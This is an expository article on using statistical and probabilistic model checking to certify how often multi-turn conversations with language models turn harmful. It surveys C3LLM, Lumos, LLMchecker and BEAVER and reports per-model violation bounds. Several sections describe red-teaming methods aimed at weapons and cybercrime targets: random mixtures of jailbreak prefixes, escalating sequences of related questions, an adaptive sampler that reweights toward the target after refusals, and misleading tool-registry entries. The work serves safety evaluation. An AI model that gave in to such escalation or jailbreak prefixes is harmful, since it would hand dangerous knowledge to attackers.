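# Can statistical model checking certify the conversational safety of language models?

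## Conversations as random processes and the method of statistical model checking

Statistical model checking is a method for measuring how often a random system breaks a rule. A tester runs the system many times, checks each run against a precisely stated property, and uses the results to compute a bound on the probability that a run violates it. The method comes from the verification of computer systems, and *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) cites applications in hardware, biology and cybersecurity. A conversation with a large language model is also a random system, and those who deploy or regulate these models would like to know how likely a conversation is to turn harmful over several turns. Whether statistical model checking can give a guarantee about that probability that an outsider could audit depends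 first on what kind of random process a conversation is.

### Why a conversation is random

*Conversational Complexity for Assessing Risk in Large Language Models* (2024) defines a conversation as an alternating sequence of user messages and model replies, u₁, m₁, u₂, m₂ and so on. The history after turn i is everything up to and including mᵢ. Both the user's messages and the model's replies are subject to chance.

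On the model's side, randomness enters with every token (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark). Given a text, a language model computes a probability for each token that might come next. The software draws one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation, so the same question can get a refusal one time and an answer the next. A tester can remove this randomness by always taking the most probable token (greedy decoding), but the result may then describe a different system from the one the public uses. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) reports that greedy tests systematically underestimate risk, and that the share of risk they miss was largest in the stronger, more safety-tuned models. If a prompt draws a harmful reply with probability q, the chance of at least one harmful reply in k independent tries is 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. For q = 0.01 and k = 100 this is 63%,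 while a greedy test of the same prompt may show a refusal every time.

The user's side varies as well, and there no program computes the probabilities. Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, illustrate the range with a benchmark of 20 attack scripts, each five messages long. Recombining the 100 messages freely gives 100⁵, or ten billion, possible scripts, of which the benchmark tries 20. To speak of a probability at all, the tester has to supply a user model, meaning whatever generates the user's side of a test conversation. It might be a random walk over a graph of related queries, a second language model playing a persona, or a replay of real users' logs. The user model and the language model together determine a conversation distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible conversation. A violation probability is always relative to one such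 distribution. (If the user simply chooses messages, with no stated probabilities, the process is a Markov decision process and has no single violation probability.)

### The history as the state

A Markov chain is a random process whose next state depends only on its current state. Katoen's *Modeling and Verification of Probabilistic Systems* formally defines the version that model checkers use as a countable set of states, a probability of starting in each state, a probability for each transition, and a labeling that lists the facts true in each state. The probabilities of the transitions leaving any state sum to 1.

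The latest message alone cannot serve as the state of a conversation, because the reply to "And how much of it?" depends on what "it" was three turns ago. If the state is the whole history, the Markov condition holds automatically, because the state already includes everything earlier. From history hᵢ, the process moves to a longer history by adding a user message u and a reply m. The probability of that step is the probability of u given hᵢ, which the user model fixes, multiplied by the probability of m given hᵢ and u, which the language model fixes. Almost any process becomes a Markov chain when its state includes its whole history, so meeting the condition this way shows little about conversations in particular. The state must also include everything else the reply depends on, such as web pages the product looks up or notes it keeps on a user between sessions.

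The drawback of modelling a language model as a Markov chain is the number of states. In *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) counted them at the level of single tokens. With a vocabulary of T tokens and a context window (the longest text the model can take in) of K tokens, the number of states grows as Tᴷ. Their toy model, with two tokens and a window of three, has 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states, few enough to print the whole table of transition probabilities. For GPT-3, a model from 2020, the table would have about 10⁹⁶³² non-zero entries.

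The states also do not repeat while the context window is filling. Each new token lengthens the text, so the process never returns to an earlier state; Zekri and colleagues call such states transient. Two separate conversations may share an opening line, but after a few turns they almost never share a full history. We therefore cannot estimate the transition probabilities by counting how often each state leads to each other state, as we could for a small Markov chain. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) gives a lower count of states by excluding gibberish, which makes up most token sequences. If only b tokens can sensibly follow any given text, the number of states drops to the order of T·bᴷ⁻¹. This number still grows exponentially with length. With b = 3, a reply of 100 tokens has about 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible wordings.

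### Properties in PCTL

Ordinary model checking takes a finite set of states, the transitions between them, and a requirement written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. An algorithm searches the states and either confirms the requirement or returns a counterexample, a path that breaks it. A typical requirement is that the system never reaches a failure state. Checking this is of little use for chatbots. Wang and colleagues point out that in a large space of conversations it is possible to find a catastrophic one for any language model, so a yes-or-no check cannot distinguish a safer model from a more dangerous one.

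Probabilistic model checking assesses how likely a failure is. The teaching slides for PRISM, a program that performs such checks, replace the requirement that no path reaches "fail" with P<0.1 [ F fail ], which reads "the probability of ever reaching fail is below 0.1". The notation belongs to probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which Hansson and Jonsson introduced in 1994. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of verification methods, recommends PCTL for language-model agents because their safety is probabilistic, whereas in the standard temporal logics a property either holds or fails.

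PCTL formulas combine labels, which are statements that are true or false after each exchange, such as *harm* (the latest reply was harmful) or *refusal*. A judge (a person, a program or another language model) decides which labels hold, and its errors affect every result. If each step is a user message and its reply, five operators are enough to express most claims about conversational safety.

| Operator | Reading | Example |
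|---|---|---|
| X φ | φ holds at the next step | X *refusal*: the next reply is a refusal |
| F≤10 φ | φ holds eventually, within ten steps | F≤10 *harm*: some reply in the first ten exchanges is harmful |
| G≤10 φ | φ holds always, for ten steps | G≤10 ¬*harm*: none of the first ten replies is harmful |
| φ U≤10 ψ | φ holds until ψ does, and ψ holds within ten steps | ¬*dose* U≤10 *warning*: no reply names a drug dose until one has carried a warning |
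| P≥p [ … ] | the bracketed statement has probability at least p | P≥0.99 [ G≤10 ¬*harm* ]: at least 99% of conversations pass ten exchanges without harm |

The first four operators describe a single conversation, while the fifth describes the whole distribution, which is what a certificate is about. "Always not harmful" fails in exactly those conversations where "eventually harmful" holds, so the last line of the table could equally read P≤0.01 [ F≤10 *harm* ], which caps the violation probability at 1%. Wang and colleagues certify a quantity of this form, the probability that at least one reply in a conversation of n turns reveals a given harmful target.

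The "until" operator requires its second event to happen, so a chat about gardening violates the property in the table if no warning appears, even though nobody mentions medicine. A tester who only wants to catch doses without warnings can instead set an upper limit on the probability of ¬*warning* U≤10 (*dose* ∧ ¬*warning*), the event that a dose appears before any warning.

The numerical bounds on the operators also serve a practical purpose. Without a bound, a statement such as F *harm* may remain undecided however long the conversation runs, because the next reply could always be the harmful one. The PRISM manual page *Statistical Model Checking* explains that ten steps of a simulated path are always enough to decide a property with a bound of ten. For unbounded properties, PRISM cuts paths off at 10,000 steps by default and reports an error if the property is still undecided. For conversations,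 the bound is the horizon, the maximum number of turns over which the property applies, so a certificate for ten turns gives no upper limit on harm at turn eleven.

### Checking by sampling

Hansson and Jonsson calculated the probability in a PCTL formula directly from the chain, by tracing which states can reach which others and solving a system of linear equations. The computation grows with the number of states. In 2002, Younes and Simmons proposed drawing sample runs instead, in *Probabilistic Verification of Discrete Event Systems Using Acceptance Sampling*. Their procedure requires only that someone can generate runs of the system. It tests a hypothesis, such as that at least 99% of conversations stay free of harm. The tester sets limits in advance on the chance of wrongly rejecting the hypothesis and of wrongly accepting it, and chooses a narrow band around 99% within which either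 verdict is acceptable. Tests of this kind can stop early when the evidence strongly favors one verdict.

Hérault, Lassaigne and colleagues (2004), in *Approximate Probabilistic Model Checking*, used samples to estimate the probability itself, with a margin of error. They compared their program with PRISM's calculation on the dining philosophers, a standard exercise in which processes compete for shared resources. With 3 philosophers the system had 770 states, and PRISM took 0.4 seconds while sampling took 35. With 25 philosophers and about 10²⁴ states, PRISM took 2,470 seconds and sampling 531. At 30 philosophers PRISM ran out of memory, while sampling finished in 823 seconds. Sampling keeps only one run in memory at a time, so states that never turn up take up no memory. This is the method's main attraction for conversations, which have even more possible histories than the dining philosophers.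 Sampling also relies less on the Markov property than the previous pages might suggest. Legay and Delahaye (2010), in *Statistical Model Checking*, note that it needs the property only when one P operator is nested inside another.

Applied to a chatbot, the procedure runs as follows.

1. The tester fixes the language model (version and settings included), the user model, the property, the horizon and the judge.
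2. The tester draws n conversations independently. Each begins with an empty history, and user model and language model alternate until the horizon, or until the property is settled.
3. The judge labels the replies. A conversation that violates the property scores 1 and any other scores 0. Three harmful replies in one conversation still make a single 1.
4. The tester divides the number of violations by n and computes, at a chosen confidence level, a bound on the true violation probability.

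The word "independently" is important in this list. If 700 conversations share 20 randomly chosen personas, or if the chatbot carries memories from one test into the next, the outcomes are correlated and the sample contains less information than 700 independent conversations would.

### The Okamoto bound

How large n has to be follows from an inequality that Okamoto, in *Some inequalities relating to the partial sum of binomial probabilities*, proved in 1959. Let p be the true violation probability and p̂ the share of violations in the sample. The chance that p̂ exceeds p by ε or more is at most e^(−2nε²), whatever p may be. The same limit applies to the chance that p̂ falls short by ε or more, so a miss in either direction has probability at most 2e^(−2nε²). If the tester is willing to accept a miss with probability δ, it is enough that 2e^(−2nε²) ≤ δ, and solving for n gives

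n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(2/0.05) = ln 40 ≈ 3.689. A margin of ±0.05 requires 3.689/0.005, which rounds up to 738 conversations. A margin of ±0.01 requires 3.689/0.0002, or 18,445 conversations.

A margin five times narrower requires 25 times as many conversations, because the sample size is inversely proportional to ε². The sample size grows only logarithmically as the error chance δ shrinks. Hérault and colleagues set δ to one in ten billion in their experiments. At a margin of ±0.01, the formula above then gives 118,595 runs, between six and seven times the number for 95% confidence. (Their paper uses a looser inequality that requires eight times as many runs. PRISM, whose manual credits them with the method, uses the smaller number.) The formula doesn't depend on p or on the number of possible conversations, so a sample of 738 gives the same guarantee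 for a distribution over a thousand conversations as for one over 10⁴⁷.

A margin of ±0.05 is not much help to someone worried about rare events. If 37 of the 738 conversations contain a violation, the estimate is 5% and the interval runs from almost zero to 10%. The Okamoto bound must hold for every p, including those near one half, where samples vary most, so it requires more conversations than necessary when violations are rare. Budde and colleagues recommend the Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses the exact binomial distribution to find the violation probabilities compatible with the observed count at the chosen confidence level.

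Running the conversations takes time too. In *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (2026), statistical model checking of a simulation with a single language-model agent took 8,917 seconds for 20 runs, compared with about 2 seconds without the language model. Twenty runs were enough because the quantity being measured, the share of satisfied agents, barely varied. At that speed, 738 runs in a row would take almost four days, although independent runs can execute in parallel on several machines.

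### What 95% confidence means

Budde and colleagues define confidence in terms of repetition. Suppose auditors repeat the same audit many times, each time drawing fresh conversations from the same distribution and computing an interval. The procedure has 95% confidence if, in the long run, at least 95% of those intervals contain the true violation probability, whatever that probability is.

Many tools compute intervals that do not meet this definition. The usual textbook interval, the Wald interval, reaches its stated confidence level only on average over possible values of p, and it does worst near 0 and 1. Its width depends on the variation within the sample, so when the sample contains no violations, the interval shrinks to the single point zero. Ten conversations without a violation would then be enough to conclude that a chatbot is perfectly safe. An auditor therefore needs to know which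 type of interval was used when a tool reports 95% confidence.

The confidence percentage is easy to misread even when the computation is sound. It is not a percentage of conversations, since an audit can find with 95% confidence that at least 40% of conversations go wrong. Nor is it the probability that the computed interval is correct. The true violation probability p is a fixed number that the interval either contains or misses, and the auditor would need prior probabilities for the different values of p to say how likely the interval is to contain it. Specialists make similar mistakes. Younes and Simmons first bound the probability of rejecting a hypothesis given that it is true, which is what their test provides. The formulas on the next page instead bound the probability that the hypothesis is true given that the test rejected it, which does not follow.

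The confidence level accounts only for sampling error. If real users write differently from the user model, a larger sample gives a more precise estimate for the wrong distribution of conversations. For an audit, a certificate is therefore a bound on the violation probability, together with its confidence level and the conditions under which it holds.

### Three positions

Researchers disagree about how to evaluate a system of this kind. Wang and colleagues define distributions over sequences of queries, sample from them, use a judge model to mark each reply, and report confidence intervals for the probability of a catastrophic reply. On this view, a certificate about a stated distribution is more useful than a success rate on a fixed list of attacks because it covers sequences that nobody has tried.

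*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) presents LLMchecker, a tool that builds a Markov chain of possible continuations from a given text. At each step, it keeps only the most probable tokens and groups the rest in a terminal state. A conventional model checker then computes the exact probability that this reduced chain satisfies a PCTL property, so there is no sampling error. The result applies only to this simplified version of the text generation, over a limited length.

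A third group doubts that either kind of result can certify a deployment, even if the mathematics is correct. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) prove bounds for AI agents that attempt a dangerous task in several stages and fail every test. To apply these bounds to deployment, they assume that the agent's success probabilities in the test are at least as high as those in deployment, after every possible history. They call this the transport assumption and state that the audit does not test it. A certificate from sampled conversations needs a similar assumption linking the user model to the people who will use the chatbot, and the 738 conversations provide no evidence about whether it holds.

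## The case for certifying by sampling conversations

Wang and colleagues expect every language model to fail in some conversation, so they certify how often harm occurs. Members of the same group at the University of Illinois had already made this argument about bias. In *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out that a successful attack proves that a biased reply exists but doesn't show how common such replies are. A benchmark does give a rate, but only for its own prompts, which the model may have seen in training. A probability over a very large set of prompts avoids both problems and lets testers compare models.

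The size of the probability also matters because of the scale of use. Angell, Singhal and colleagues note in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that when people query models billions of times a day, even rare failures will occur. A billion queries produce a thousand harmful replies at a rate of one per million, and ten million at a rate of one per hundred.

A tester who samples needs only to send messages and read replies. Other verification methods analyze the network's weights, which outsiders cannot see in a closed model, and they lose precision as networks grow. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes black-box statistical certification as "the strongest attainable guarantees for real-world deployments", though those who calculate probabilities from open models would dispute this. The work required is also predictable, since the sample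 size does not grow with the number of possible conversations. The *Lumos* tests, some of which used a graph with over 100,000 nodes and four million edges, spent 99% of their running time waiting for the language model to reply.

### Single-turn certificates for bias

LLMCert-B, the tool from the 2025 work on bias, tests a model on pairs of prompts that differ only in a demographic detail, such as requests to complete a sentence about a man or a woman in the same profession. The tool puts the same random prefix in front of both prompts, and a detector checks whether the two replies differ in a biased way. Fifty random prefixes give fifty yes-or-no outcomes, from which the tool computes a Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability of an unbiased pair of replies. Some prefixes are random tokens, and others are random mixtures of known jailbreaks (texts meant to bypass a model's safety training).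 A third kind adds noise to a jailbreak's numerical representation inside the model, which requires an open model.

The mixtures revealed bias that a fixed test missed. With one well-known jailbreak added unchanged before the prompts, GPT-4 gave unbiased replies 99.9% of the time on a dataset about professions. With random mixtures built around the same jailbreak, the average bounds on its probability of giving an unbiased reply were 0.80 and 0.96. But mixing did not always make an attack stronger. On a second dataset, about racial stereotypes, Mistral-7B gave unbiased replies 73% of the time with the original jailbreak, while its bounds for the mixtures were 0.85 and 0.99. Chaudhary and colleagues say their certificates describe average behavior over the prefixes, not the worst case. Their detector for the professions dataset agreed with human judgments of bias in 76% of cases, so the bounds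 apply to how often the detector finds no bias rather than how often replies are unbiased.

### C3LLM: from prompts to conversations

Wang and colleagues presented C3LLM, which extends the method to whole conversations, at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026. They started with 68 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test collection, 28 about chemical or biological weapons and 40 about cybercrime. Each request is the target of one scenario. Three language models wrote milder questions related to each target, and the researchers kept 100 questions per scenario.

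The questions form a graph. An embedding model converts each question into a list of numbers, and the cosine similarity of two lists measures how close the questions are in meaning. Two questions are neighbors if their similarity is between 0.4 and 0.8, so they are related but not nearly identical. A test conversation consists of five different questions from the graph, and this sequence may or may not resemble what real users type. C3LLM has four ways to choose the questions.

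- *Random node with jailbreak.* The sampler ignores the edges and picks each question uniformly from those not yet used. With probability 0.2, it puts a jailbreak text in front of a question.
- *Graph path, vanilla.* The sampler picks the last question uniformly and works backward, choosing each earlier question uniformly from the unused neighbors of the one after it.
- *Graph path with a harmful target.* This works the same way, except that the last question must be similar to the target, again between 0.4 and 0.8.
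- *Adaptive with rejection.* The sampler starts anywhere and moves forward along edges. If the model answers, neighbors at least as close to the target as the current question get a weight of 2.5 and the rest a weight of 1. If the model refuses, the weights are reversed.

To illustrate the weights, suppose a question has six unused neighbors closer to the target and four farther away. After the model answers, the next question is one of the closer six with probability (6 × 2.5)/(6 × 2.5 + 4) = 15/19, or 79%. After it refuses, that probability is 6/(6 + 4 × 2.5) = 6/16, or 37.5%. The simulated user can adapt only by moving between prewritten questions, so it adapts much less than a determined person could.

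For each scenario and distribution, Wang and colleagues sampled 50 question sequences and put them to the model. GPT-4o judged the conversations, counting one as a violation if any of its five replies revealed the target. They computed a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability of a violation. This gave 272 intervals from 13,600 conversations for each of the six models they tested.

### Results and baselines

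The table shows the results for cybercrime. Each entry gives the median of the 40 lower bounds and the median of the 40 upper bounds on the violation probability.

| Model | Random node with jailbreak | Graph path, vanilla | Graph path, harmful target | Adaptive with rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 0.0–7.1% | 0.1–10.6% | 0.1–10.6% | 0.0–7.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8–20.5% | 12.3–37.1% | 19.5–46.7% | 19.5–46.7% |
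| gpt-oss-120b | 8.6–31.4% | 22.9–50.8% | 30.9–59.7% | 31.8–60.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.4–66.3% | 26.4–54.8% | 43.2–71.8% | 39.3–68.2% |
| Mistral Large | 65.2–89.2% | 40.3–69.1% | 53.3–80.5% | 56.5–83.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.1–93.5% | 47.2–75.3% | 54.3–81.3% | 54.3–81.3% |

DeepSeek-R1's highest entry corresponds to 42 or 43 harmful conversations out of 50 in a typical scenario. That entry, 72% to 94%, summarizes 40 separate intervals, so it is not a 95% confidence interval for the model's risk across all cybercrime conversations. With 272 intervals per model, an auditor should also expect a few to miss the true value. Nova Premier's figures are low largely because its built-in guardrails often block risky content. The certificate therefore applies to the whole product, including its filters.

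A model's risk varied widely with the subject. In the chemical and biological scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4 had median lower and upper bounds of 0.1% and 10.6% under all four distributions, equivalent to one harmful conversation in 50. For cybercrime, two of the distributions produced about 16 in 50. The most damaging distribution also differed between models. Jailbreak texts worked best on DeepSeek-R1 and Mistral Large, while Claude Sonnet 4 and gpt-oss-120b were more vulnerable to sequences of related questions. Certifying Claude Sonnet 4 on the jailbreak distribution alone would have made it look considerably safer on cybercrime than it was.

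The transcripts suggest why multi-turn tests find more harm. Models that refused a question on its own sometimes answered it after other questions, even unrelated ones, and earlier turns made vague questions more specific. On one randomly chosen scenario, longer conversations raised the bounds for Llama, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4, but made little difference for gpt-oss-120b and Mistral Large. Changing the number of questions or the similarity thresholds also had little effect, but the researchers again checked only one scenario, and varied the thresholds only for Llama.

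The six models date from 2024 and 2025, and none is still current. In a 2026 summary for Amazon's science website, Wang's co-authors at Amazon repeat the results and describe the models as those "available at the time of the study". Amazon has since introduced a Nova 2 family, and the *Lumos* researchers cite its technical report as evidence that industry has adopted black-box certification. The C3LLM code is open source, so anyone with access to a newer model can repeat the test. Until someone does, the intervals illustrate the method but provide little evidence about the chatbots people use today.

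Wang and colleagues also compared their certificates with two fixed tests built from the same 100 questions. The first sent each question to the model on its own, and the second arranged the questions into 20 fixed sequences of five. For cybercrime, the researchers counted how many of the 160 combinations of scenario and distribution had a certified lower bound more than 0.05 above the harm rate in the fixed test. The count was 157 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Claude Sonnet 4 when the comparison was with the single-question test. It was 22 for DeepSeek-R1, 16 for Claude Sonnet 4, 2 for gpt-oss-120b and 0 for Nova Premier when the comparison was with the fixed sequences.

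The single-question comparison is unfair because a conversation with five questions has five chances to go wrong. If each question independently had a 10% chance of a harmful answer, 41% of five-question conversations would contain at least one. Much of the gap could appear even if context had no effect. The comparison with fixed sequences is fairer but also strict, because with 50 samples the lower bound can be almost 15 percentage points below the observed rate. Even so, the highest count for cybercrime was 38 out of 160, for Mistral Large. This is modest evidence that fixed sequences underestimate risk. The stronger argument for certificates is that they come with a margin of error and apply to a stated distribution.

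### Proportions of probability and numbers of conversations

Certificates of this kind are easy to over-interpret. Wang and colleagues, for example, conclude from an interval of [0.4, 0.6] that, with high confidence, at least 0.4 × n sequences can trigger a catastrophic reply, where n is the number of sequences in the distribution, up to ten billion. This holds only if all sequences are equally likely. Suppose that only one of ten billion sequences is harmful, but the sampler picks it half the time. The violation probability is then 0.5, so [0.4, 0.6] is a correct interval, but the same reasoning would wrongly give at least four billion harmful sequences.

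Only one of the four distributions in C3LLM, the random-node one, makes all question sequences equally likely, and only before the sampler adds jailbreak texts. On a graph path, the probability of each step depends on how many unused neighbors are available. If one path has two choices at each of its four steps and another has 50, the first path is 25⁴, or about 390,000, times as likely as the second. An interval of [0.4, 0.6] supports the claim that at least 40% of conversations from the sampler that produced it turn harmful, so the certificate means little without an exact description of that sampler.

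### Lumos: distributions as programs

Lumos is a programming language for writing such descriptions. Its developers argue that ordinary test scripts mix the safety requirement with technical details, so policymakers and safety researchers who are not engineers cannot check them. A Lumos program specifies how to produce one random test and what counts as a success, and the language handles the repetition and the statistics. Chaudhary and colleagues give a three-turn version of C3LLM's graph path as one example.

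1. The program defines the graph, with questions as nodes and edges between similar questions.
2. An instruction called `estimateProb` sets the confidence level, the number of runs and the type of interval, here Clopper–Pearson.
3. The program samples a first question from all nodes, a second from the neighbors of the first, and a third from the unused neighbors of the second. A weighting function determines how likely each choice is.
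4. It sends the first question to the model and stores the reply. It then sends the second question together with the conversation so far, and does the same with the third.
5. An instruction called `toEstimate` records a success if the judge finds all three replies safe.

The program estimates the probability that no reply in the first three exchanges is harmful, written G≤3 ¬*harm* in PCTL. The adaptive version needs only a few changes. It also records each question's similarity to the target and, before choosing the next question, checks whether the model refused.

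Writing the sampler as a program exposes details that a prose description can hide. The Lumos program samples the first question and walks forward, whereas Wang and colleagues sample the last question and walk backward. With equal weights, the two methods produce different distributions. For example, on a path from question a through b to c, where a has two neighbors and c has twenty, the forward walk moves from a to b with probability 1/2, while the backward walk moves from c to b with probability 1/20. The other factors are the same, so the forward sampler produces this conversation ten times as often, ignoring paths that reach a dead end. If harmful conversations tend to start or end in sparse parts of the graph, the two samplers will give different violation probabilities for the same model.

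The statistics also depend on conditions that the program cannot enforce. The runs must be independent, so a judge that is a language model must start a new session each time and not reuse stored answers. The judge and other tools must also behave the same way throughout the test. The weighting function, the similarity scores and the judge are external code, so a reader of the program must check them separately. Still, the programs are short. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote correct versions of all the specifications in *Lumos* from plain-English descriptions, which the researchers revised up to three times, and these programs were half as long as its Python equivalents.

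The language also applies to models other than chatbots. In one test, the researchers showed simulated street scenes to Qwen2-VL, a model that answers questions about images, and asked whether a right turn was possible. The correct answer was always yes. With 200 scenes for each type of weather, the 95% interval for the probability of a correct answer was 0.78 to 0.88 in clear weather and 0.03 to 0.10 in heavy rain.

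### Certifying danger and certifying safety

The heavy-rain result is a certificate of danger because it shows that the model usually fails under the stated conditions. C3LLM's headline results are also certificates of danger. A lower bound of 72.1% on the violation probability is strong evidence against using DeepSeek-R1 where people might ask such questions. A certificate of safety requires an upper bound low enough for the intended use, and samples of 50 do not provide one. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) gives the Clopper–Pearson formula for a clean record, which yields an upper bound of 7.1% when all 50 conversations are clean. This is the lowest upper bound any model can get in C3LLM, however safe it is. A model that turned harmful in 1% of conversations would still have a 60% chance of a clean record. LLMCert-B has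 the same limit, so its best average lower bound for unbiased replies is 0.93.

Wang and colleagues sometimes infer more safety from their intervals than this allows. In an additional test of 30 scenarios about illegal activities, they suggest that Claude Sonnet 4 "may be acceptable" for that domain in their setting. Its median upper bounds ranged from 8.9% to 13.7%, depending on the distribution, and the highest is compatible with about one harmful conversation in seven. Small samples also weaken the original argument that probabilities let us compare models. On the vanilla graph path for chemical and biological scenarios, Nova Premier and Claude Sonnet 4 had the same median bounds, 0.1% and 10.6%. One could be many times safer than the other, and the test would not show it. Fifty conversations can distinguish models that fail often from models that fail rarely, but ranking the safer ones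 requires far larger samples.

*Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh, 2025), a newer paper from the same group, tests AI agents that choose software tools from a public registry, to which outsiders can add misleading entries. It reports only an upper bound on the probability that the agent chooses well in every one of ten rounds, because a low upper bound shows that the true success rate is low. With 1,000 trials, this bound fell to about 0.20 in the two hardest tests, so the agents failed at least about 80% of the time. A thousand trials without a failure would have limited the failure probability to about 0.3%, so sampling can certify a fair degree of safety when the system is good enough.

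The choice of distribution also depends on whether the aim is to show danger or safety. In the tests by Yeon and colleagues, the generator of misleading tools takes the agent's previous choice into account, which makes failures more frequent. They expect that without this step most trials would be uninformative and the bound would be close to the agent's performance on clean registries. Concentrating on likely failures is an efficient way to show danger, and one plausible distribution with a high failure rate is enough to show it. A safety claim, however, has to hold for the many distributions that actual users produce.

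One way around this is to cover every user within some limit. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) gives lower bounds on the probability that a conversation stays safe against the worst possible user. The simplest bound multiplies the guarantees for single turns, so it shrinks quickly as the conversation gets longer. If each turn is safe with probability at least 0.95, the bound is 0.60 for ten turns and 0.36 for twenty. Grouping similar stages of a conversation improves the bound, in one example from 0.12 to 0.24 over twenty turns. But the user may only make small character-level changes (up to five in the main experiments) to a set of reference messages. The guarantee does not cover someone who rephrases a request or works up to it gradually, which is how the attacks in C3LLM operate.

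When harm is rare, small samples cannot certify danger either. Nazeri and colleagues sampled replies to a single prompt at two settings of temperature, which controls how random the output is. Four replies were harmful at a temperature of 1.0 and none at 0.7, where the lower bound stayed at zero although a harmful reply may still have been possible. They report that this often happens with well-aligned models, for which a nonzero lower bound requires a very large number of samples.

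## The case for calculating harm probabilities from a model

When a tester samples a reply and a judge marks it, the test records only whether the reply was harmful. The language model also computed the probability of every possible next token as it wrote the reply, so the software could have recorded how likely that reply was and what the likely alternatives were. Researchers who calculate harm probabilities argue that counting outcomes wastes this information. Some add up the model's token probabilities. Others study agents that act over many steps, so they fit a small Markov chain to records of past runs and calculate harm probabilities from the chain.

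### Adding up a token tree

For a fixed prompt, the possible replies form a tree. The root is the empty reply, and each branch adds one token, with the probability the model assigns to it given the prompt and the reply so far. One run of the network on an unfinished reply, called a forward pass, gives the probabilities of all possible next tokens. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of that reply, and adding up the probabilities of all harmful replies gives the violation probability. This sum has no sampling error, so it needs no confidence level.

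Checking every possible reply would also take far too long. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, there are 22.5 billion replies of just two tokens. Every practical method leaves most of the tree of possible replies unexplored, and its guarantee depends on how it treats the probability of the unexplored part.

A toy model with three tokens shows the effect. Every reply has two tokens, and the judge marks bb, bc and cc as harmful. Each cell gives the probability of the second token, followed by the probability of the whole reply.

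| First token | then a | then b | then c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a (0.7) | 0.8, aa = 0.56 | 0.15, ab = 0.105 | 0.05, ac = 0.035 |
| b (0.2) | 0.5, ba = 0.10 | 0.3, bb = 0.06 | 0.2, bc = 0.04 |
| c (0.1) | 0.2, ca = 0.02 | 0.2, cb = 0.02 | 0.6, cc = 0.06 |

The true violation probability is 0.06 + 0.04 + 0.06 = 0.16. If the tester keeps only the two most likely tokens at each step, this discards every reply starting with c (0.1), plus ac (0.035) and bc (0.04), for a total of 0.175. The only harmful reply left is bb, so the violation probability is at least 0.06. It is at most 0.06 + 0.175 = 0.235, if every discarded reply is harmful. A tester who keeps only the most likely token at each step finds no harmful replies and discards a probability of 0.44, so the interval widens to between 0 and 0.44.

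Rescaling the kept probabilities so that they sum to 1 again gives the wrong answer for this chatbot. With two tokens per step, the result is 2/9 × 3/8, or 8.3%, which is correct for a chatbot that only ever samples from its two most likely tokens.

The missing probability grows with the length of the reply. If a method keeps at least a share α of the probability at every step, it keeps at least αᴸ over L tokens. For α = 0.99, this minimum is 92% after 8 tokens, 37% after 100 and less than 1% after 500.

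LLMchecker, the tool by Gross and colleagues, limits the tree by keeping only the most likely tokens at each step, until their probabilities add up to α or there are k of them. It can also score each partial text, for example for gendered words or similarity to a copyrighted passage, so that a PCTL formula can refer to the scores. The researchers tested six small models, all now old. With α = 0.8 and k = 15, Mistral-7B had a 3.65% probability of producing male-leaning text within five tokens of the words "The player won because", and a 0.30% probability of producing female-leaning text. Given the opening words of *Lolita*, Gemma-7B had a 33% probability of closely matching the original for five tokens, compared with 6% for the smaller Gemma-2B.

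These figures are exact for the reduced tree but are only lower bounds for the language model. With α = 0.8, the tree is guaranteed to contain only 0.8⁵, or 33%, of the probability after five tokens, and even less where the cap of 15 tokens applies. This guarantee does not rule out a true probability of male-leaning text as high as 71% for Mistral-7B. The cut-off also affected the result in a two-token test of Gemma-2B, where raising k from 9 to 32,000 increased it from 0.004 to 0.005.

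If the terminal state for discarded tokens counts as harmless, the reduced tree makes the model look safer than it is. In the toy example, the calculated probability of a harmless reply would be 94%, but the true value is 84%. The computation is also slow. The five-token check of Mistral-7B took more than 13 hours.

### Bounds from both sides

A method can avoid this error by tracking the missing probability, as *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) does. Its algorithm, also called BEAVER, works as follows.

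1. It starts with the empty reply, which has probability 1. At this point the violation probability could be anything from 0 to 1.
2. It picks the unresolved text with the highest probability.
3. If the text is unfinished, one forward pass replaces it with all its continuations. If the text is finished, the judge labels it, and its probability goes into a safe total or a harmful total.
4. It repeats the last two steps until no unresolved text has a probability above a chosen tolerance, or until it has used up its budget of forward passes.

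The harmful total is always a lower bound on the violation probability, and 1 minus the safe total is always an upper bound. Replacing a text with its continuations leaves both bounds unchanged, because the continuations have the same total probability as the text. A verdict from the judge can only narrow the interval. BEAVER also drops very unlikely tokens to save time, but it treats their probability as unresolved, so the bounds remain correct.

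In one small example, a model responds to a request to list files with computer commands, some of them dangerous. After eight forward passes, BEAVER bounds the probability of a violation between 9% and 42%. If later tokens cannot undo a violation, BEAVER can also judge unfinished texts. In this example, that saves three passes and raises the lower bound to 17%. An earlier abstract, *Beaver*, limited the method to properties of this type, called prefix-closed, such as "No harmful reply ever occurs". The current version accepts any judge that always gives the same verdict on the same text.

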